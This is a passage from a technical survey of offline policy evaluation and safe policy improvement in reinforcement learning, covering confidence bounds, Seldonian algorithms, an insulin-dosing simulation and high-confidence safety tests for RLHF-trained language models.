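*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the bootstrap whose error rate provably approaches the chosen level as data increase. It applies to problems with finite sets of states and actions, and the old policy must sometimes take every action the new one would take in the situations it reaches. The method estimates a model by counting the logged transitions, then uses the model to generate complete new sets of logs under the old policy. The variation in the new policy's estimated value across these sets determines the width of the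 interval. The method can use fragments of trajectories, and it can estimate the old policy's action probabilities from the logs.

In a small problem with two states and ten steps, this gave tighter intervals than resampling whole trajectories. With 100 trajectories, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 93 percent of trials and had an average width of 1.36, compared with 92 percent and 1.53 for resampling. The results were worse in a second problem, where an agent must walk past a cliff and loses 50 points if it falls.

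| Trajectories | Model-based: coverage | Model-based: width | Whole trajectories: coverage | Whole trajectories: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
| 100 | 86% | 95.9 | 99% | 66.5 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.57 | 94% | 5.56 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.50 | 93% | 3.52 |

With 50 trajectories, the model-based intervals are narrower but miss the true value in 28 percent of trials instead of 5 percent. With 100, they are wider and less reliable, and by 500 there is almost no difference. These miss rates count errors on either side of the interval, so they do not give the error rate of the lower end alone, which is what matters for safety.

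### Exact bounds for one-step decisions

Weighted estimates can also have exact bounds if the problem is simple enough. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, proved one for single decisions, such as choosing one article for one visitor. Their theorem assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward of 1 and that all others earn 0. With probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ, for x of at least 2,

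μ ≥ B · (weighted estimate − ε) − √( x / (2n) ),

where any negative quantity is replaced by 0. The term ε allows for random variation in the weights, and the factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for the estimate's bias. The last term allows for the random sample of situations. Since the old policy's probabilities are known, a computer can repeatedly redraw its actions in the recorded situations to calculate ε and B. The method needs no cap on the weights. An earlier version of the proof had a mistake in the bias term, which Kuzborskij and colleagues corrected without any change to the experimental results.

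They tested the bound on 10,000 artificial records that were only as informative as about 655 records from the new policy. For error rates of 10 percent or less, it was considerably tighter than three other finite-sample bounds. None of the four bounds exceeded the true value in 100 runs, so all were still conservative. A method with only a large-sample guarantee gave a bound much closer to the true value, but that bound exceeded the true value too often when the permitted error rate was small. The comparison did not include the CUT inequality.

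Kuzborskij and colleagues also used the bounds to choose among three candidate policies. On eight real classification data sets, the policies with the highest lower bounds under their method earned average rewards of 0.90 or 0.91. Choosing by a standard estimate without a bound gave averages from 0.21 to 0.91. On two of the data sets, the researchers had to raise the permitted error rate from 1 to 5 percent because none of the bounds was informative at 1 percent.

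Newer work relaxes other restrictions. Rawat describes a 2024 method that smooths the ratios with a logarithm and gives bounds that stay valid when the user selects among policies. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives bounds on the whole distribution of outcomes from one-step decisions, including when the old policy never took some of the new policy's actions.

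### Value functions and generated data

Another way to avoid multiplying many ratios in longer episodes is to use value functions, which give the expected future return from each situation and action. In 2020, Feng and colleagues used optimization to find the lowest and highest average returns given by value functions consistent with the logged transitions, and took these as the ends of the interval. Wang and colleagues point out that such methods give an interval but not the full distribution of the estimate's error, which is also useful for estimating its variance.

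Researchers have also tried adding artificial trajectories to the logs. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, start with the average return of the new policy in a generative model, and correct it with real data:

estimate = average simulated return + average( weighted real return − simulated return from the same starting state )

If the model overestimates returns, the simulated returns in the second term are also too high, so the errors cancel on average. Half of the real data trains the model and the other half supplies the correction. The halves then swap roles, and the final estimate averages the two results. The interval uses a normal approximation, and its coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples.

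A second method gives intervals for people who start in the same state, such as patients at one stage of a disease. It compares real and simulated returns from the same starting state and uses the spread of the differences to set the interval's width. Its guarantee holds for finite samples, but the coverage can fall below the chosen level by an amount that depends on how well the method estimates its weights. The proof also assumes that similar states lead to similar actions and outcomes.

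Mandyam and colleagues tested both methods on simulated inventory, robotics and sepsis problems and on hospital records. They report intervals that covered the true values and were at least as tight as those from valid methods that use only real data. But both methods need importance weights, and a few large weights can make the intervals extremely wide. When necessary, Mandyam and colleagues cap the weights at a level proportional to √n, which adds a bias that their coverage proofs don't account for.

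## From a bound to a decision to deploy

The bounds so far hold only for a policy fixed in advance, but the policy is usually learned from the same logs used to compute the bound. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues therefore combined policy search and the bound in one algorithm. The user supplies the logs, a required return m and an error rate δ. The algorithm returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found", in which case the old policy stays in use.

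They call such an algorithm safe if

Pr( it returns a policy π with ρ(π) < m ) ≤ δ

in any environment that fits the stated model, however the user sets the algorithm's other parameters. An algorithm that relies on a t-test or a bootstrap is only semi-safe, because its error rate depends on a further assumption that is not strictly true.

### One candidate, one test

Suppose a search produces two policies, both worse than the required level, and tests both on the same data at δ = 0.05. Each has up to a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so the chance of wrongly passing at least one can be as high as 10 percent. If there were 100 bad policies, each with a 5 percent chance of passing, and the errors were independent, at least one would pass more than 99 percent of the time. Thomas tried the simplest design, which picks the policy with the highest lower bound and uses that same bound as the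 safety test. Its error rates were much too high.

The published algorithm keeps most of the data for a single test:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a search set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the search set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Calculate the candidate's lower bound from the test set. Return the candidate if the bound is at least m, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

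Any learning method can do the search, and a bad one only makes "No Solution Found" more likely. But a policy with a high estimated return may have very uneven weights, and then it will fail the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore use the search set to predict the lower bound that the larger test set would give for each policy. If this prediction is below m, it is the policy's score. Otherwise, the score is the policy's estimated return. This scoring favors policies that are predicted to pass and, among those, the one with the highest estimated return.

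With few trajectories, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the search set and then fail. As a remedy, Thomas and colleagues mix each new policy with the old one:

mixed policy = α × new policy + (1 − α) × old policy

If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Cross-validation sets α by repeatedly searching on one portion of the search set and scoring the result on the rest.

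On mountain car, with m set to an estimate of the old policy's return and δ = 0.05, the exact method never changed the policy with 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900, or with only 400 when it used cross-validation. The bootstrap needed the least data. With 5,000 trajectories, all the methods found an optimal policy.

### Repeated improvement

A company that adopts a better policy will collect new data with it and may want to improve it again. Thomas and colleagues call the repeated version of their method Daedalus. It keeps a list of approved policies, starting with the original one, and collects each new batch of trajectories with the listed policy it estimates to be best. A fifth of each batch goes to the search set and the rest to the test set. When a new policy passes the test and looks better than the others, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test set.

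Emptying the test set matters because the test result determines which policy collects the next batch, and that batch influences the next candidate. Testing the candidate on the old test data would therefore be partly circular. But emptying the set leaves each new test with almost no data to start from, so the experiments used Daedalus2, which keeps the old test data. Its proof holds only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues argue that the circular influence is small compared with the slack in the exact bound, which is plausible but not a proof.

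Daedalus2, which searches repeatedly, learned faster than a single large search because better policies produced more informative data. With 200 mountain-car trajectories, the approximate methods reached an average return of about 0.6 with one search and between 0.7 and 0.86 with repeated searches. Bad policies passed less than 0.6 percent of the time on mountain car, below the allowed 5 percent. None passed on a small grid or in an advertising simulation, though the advertising result comes from only ten runs.

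The 5 percent limit on the chance of an error applies to each round separately. The ICML paper gives the limit on the chance of at least one error in k rounds as 2δ, but adding up the rounds gives kδ, as the dissertation correctly states. At δ = 0.05, this combined limit reaches 100 percent after 20 rounds. A user who wants a 5 percent limit over all 20 rounds can use δ = 0.0025 in each, which makes the variance term in the capped formula about 35 percent larger.

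### A safe algorithm may rarely propose anything

The definition of safety limits how often an algorithm returns a bad policy, so an algorithm can satisfy it by rarely returning a policy at all. Thomas describes an algorithm that gives "No Solution Found" 95 percent of the time regardless of the data. If the user sets m higher than any policy can reach, every policy this algorithm returns is bad, but the algorithm is still safe at δ = 0.05 because it returns a policy only 5 percent of the time.

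With 95 percent confidence, a safe algorithm will return either a good policy or none. This does not mean that a policy it returns is good with 95 percent confidence. If the algorithm returns a policy in 10 percent of runs, half of those policies could be bad without breaking the 5 percent limit.

For this reason Thomas renamed the method from "high confidence policy improvement" to "safe policy improvement". The old name suggested that improvement was likely. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, does offer that stronger guarantee when the current policy is far enough from optimal. But on the grid it needed more trajectories to make one change than Thomas's methods did to come close to the best policy.

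### Constraints chosen by the user

A policy can raise the average return and still do something unacceptable. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), extended the safety test to harms that the user defines. The user supplies one or more measures g, each positive when behavior is unacceptable, and an error rate for each. The designer must then build an algorithm a that satisfies, for every possible source of data D,

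Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, and quasi-Seldonian if they depend on approximations such as the t-test. The 2015 algorithm is a special case in which the only unacceptable behavior is a return below m. The framework also covers prediction. In one test on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, a constraint limited the difference between the average errors in men's and women's predicted grades.

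For sequences of decisions, the user scores each episode for harm, for instance −1 if something bad happened and 0 otherwise. The algorithm may then change the policy only if there is high confidence that the average score will not get worse. The user has to recognize a bad outcome but doesn't need to know which policies cause it.

### The insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested this on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal trials. Before each meal, a simple rule sets the insulin dose:

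dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

CF and CR must be tuned for each patient. If CR is too small, the patient gets too much insulin and blood sugar can fall dangerously low. A physician was assumed to have given a range for each parameter, and the ranges included some dangerous values. Each day's data came from a pair of values chosen at random from these ranges.

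The algorithm could choose among 27 smaller regions, each covering a quarter of the original. The return penalized any departure from the target blood sugar, with twice the weight on low values. The constraint, with δ = 0.05, was that the penalty for low blood sugar alone must not increase.

With only 27 candidates, the algorithm can test them all on the same data and split δ among the tests. For large samples, splitting δ makes the t-test margin about 77 percent wider than for one test. Reweighting is simple because there is only one random draw a day. Each candidate's estimate, before a further correction with an approximate patient model, is the average over the days whose values fell in its region. After a month, each candidate has only seven or eight such days, too few to assume a normal distribution.

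The algorithm nevertheless worked well in 200 trials. It sometimes proposed a change after one month of data and always did so after about 180 days. None of its changes increased the low-blood-sugar penalty. A similar algorithm without the constraint often made low blood sugar worse when data were scarce, even though its return already penalized low blood sugar. The constraint caused little delay, because the constrained algorithm began to propose changes frequently at roughly the point when the unconstrained one also met the 5 percent limit, about 75 days.

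### Safety tests for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on the earlier Safe RLHF. Both methods use human comparisons of pairs of answers to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. Both methods then train the language model to earn high rewards while keeping its average cost below a threshold. Safe RLHF ends there, so it does not guarantee that the finished model meets the threshold.

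HC-RLHF adds a safety margin to the cost during training, which makes the candidate more likely to pass a later test. The candidate answers prompts set aside for that test, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found". Unlike the advertising tests, this one needs no importance weights, because the candidate can answer the test prompts before any user sees it.

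In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 trials without an unsafe model would happen only about 4 percent of the time. But every candidate passed its test, so the trials do not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. In a single run with a 3-billion-parameter model, both methods met cost thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

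Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the two methods' answers, using the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Comparison | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Overall, safety-related prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |

The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, which may differ from actual harm. The cost model's training formula uses only the difference between two answers' costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the human comparisons equally well but could make a language model that passed the safety test fail it. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful answers toward higher costs and harmless ones toward lower costs. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so their formula doesn't set zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful answers.

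*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) offers a guarantee without a held-out test. The guarantee assumes that human preferences follow a particular mathematical model and that some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin. If the preference model is wrong, the method has no separate test to reveal the error.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a limit on how far the new policy may depart from a safe one. The limit applies to the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for any action, so it also caps the importance weights. The method starts near the safe policy, raises the limit step by step, and stops before the estimated risk plus an allowance for error exceeds the user's tolerance. To apply the limit, the system draws actions and rejects some at random.

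Their guarantee covers the expected risk, averaged over the data used to set the limit. One unlucky data set can still produce a policy whose risk is too high, and no δ limits how often that happens. The proof also requires the chosen limit to be stable when one data point changes. On medical questions, the underlying calibration method controlled the share of false claims in answers while keeping more of the true ones than existing methods did.

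### When the assumptions fail

**The environment changes.** Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are then only approximate, and note that companies often retrain advertising policies daily because of such changes. Slow change is also a risk because it can go unnoticed. If a policy's return falls by 0.01 a month, an average over the past year overstates its current return by about 0.06, yet the logs show no sudden break. In the experiments in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), slow changes could make algorithms that ignored them more likely to deploy unsafe policies. Its method allows for change but assumes that performance follows a smooth trend.

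*Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) instead assumes that rewards change only at known times, such as the start of each week, and says that arbitrary change may be impossible to handle. Thomas also warns that, through repeated learning, Daedalus may settle on a policy with almost no randomness. Data from that policy would be little help in evaluating alternatives if the environment later changed. For language models, the equivalent danger is that the prompts change, for example when users reword harmful requests to avoid detection.

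**The recorded action probabilities are wrong.** If the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 but the log records 0.25, the weight for that step is twice what it should be. Ten such errors in one trajectory multiply its weight by 1,024. The best protection is to have the system log each action's probability when it chooses the action. The average weight also provides a partial check. Correct weights have an expected value of at most 1, so an average far above 1 suggests an error in the log, though an average near 1 does not prove that the log is right.

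**Some records are corrupt.** Hospital data may come from handwritten notes, with missing entries or the wrong drug name. Ozisik and Thomas showed in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) that even one corrupt record can void the guarantee of some existing safety tests. They propose a more robust test that caps the weights. With 10,000 trajectories and a cap of 10, for example, changing one record can move the average by at most 0.001. The test remains valid if the user knows the maximum number of corrupt records, but that number is hard to determine.

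**The reward or constraint omits the harm.** In the insulin experiment, the constrained algorithm often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not cover. When Thomas and colleagues reran the experiment with a constraint on high blood sugar, the algorithm satisfied it. A constraint can only cover harms that someone has thought of, and Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address the others.

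**A policy with a good average can still cause rare disasters.** Chittepu and colleagues' models passed a test of average cost, but the cost model still classed about 1 to 3 percent of their answers as harmful. One solution is to give each episode a return of 1 if it avoids disaster and 0 otherwise. The average return is then the probability of avoiding disaster, and the usual lower bound applies, even if the old policy could never have produced some of the new policy's disasters.

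Rare events still require a lot of data. Even if every weight is 1 and no disaster appears in the logs, the capped bound requires about 8,600 episodes to show with 95 percent confidence that disasters occur less than once in 1,000 episodes. A t-test is dangerous here because a sample without disasters has no variance, so the test would put the risk at zero. When harm varies in severity, a user may want to bound the spread of outcomes or the worst few percent. The 2021 work on off-policy variance estimation addresses the spread, and the 2026 bounds for one-step decisions also cover the worst outcomes.
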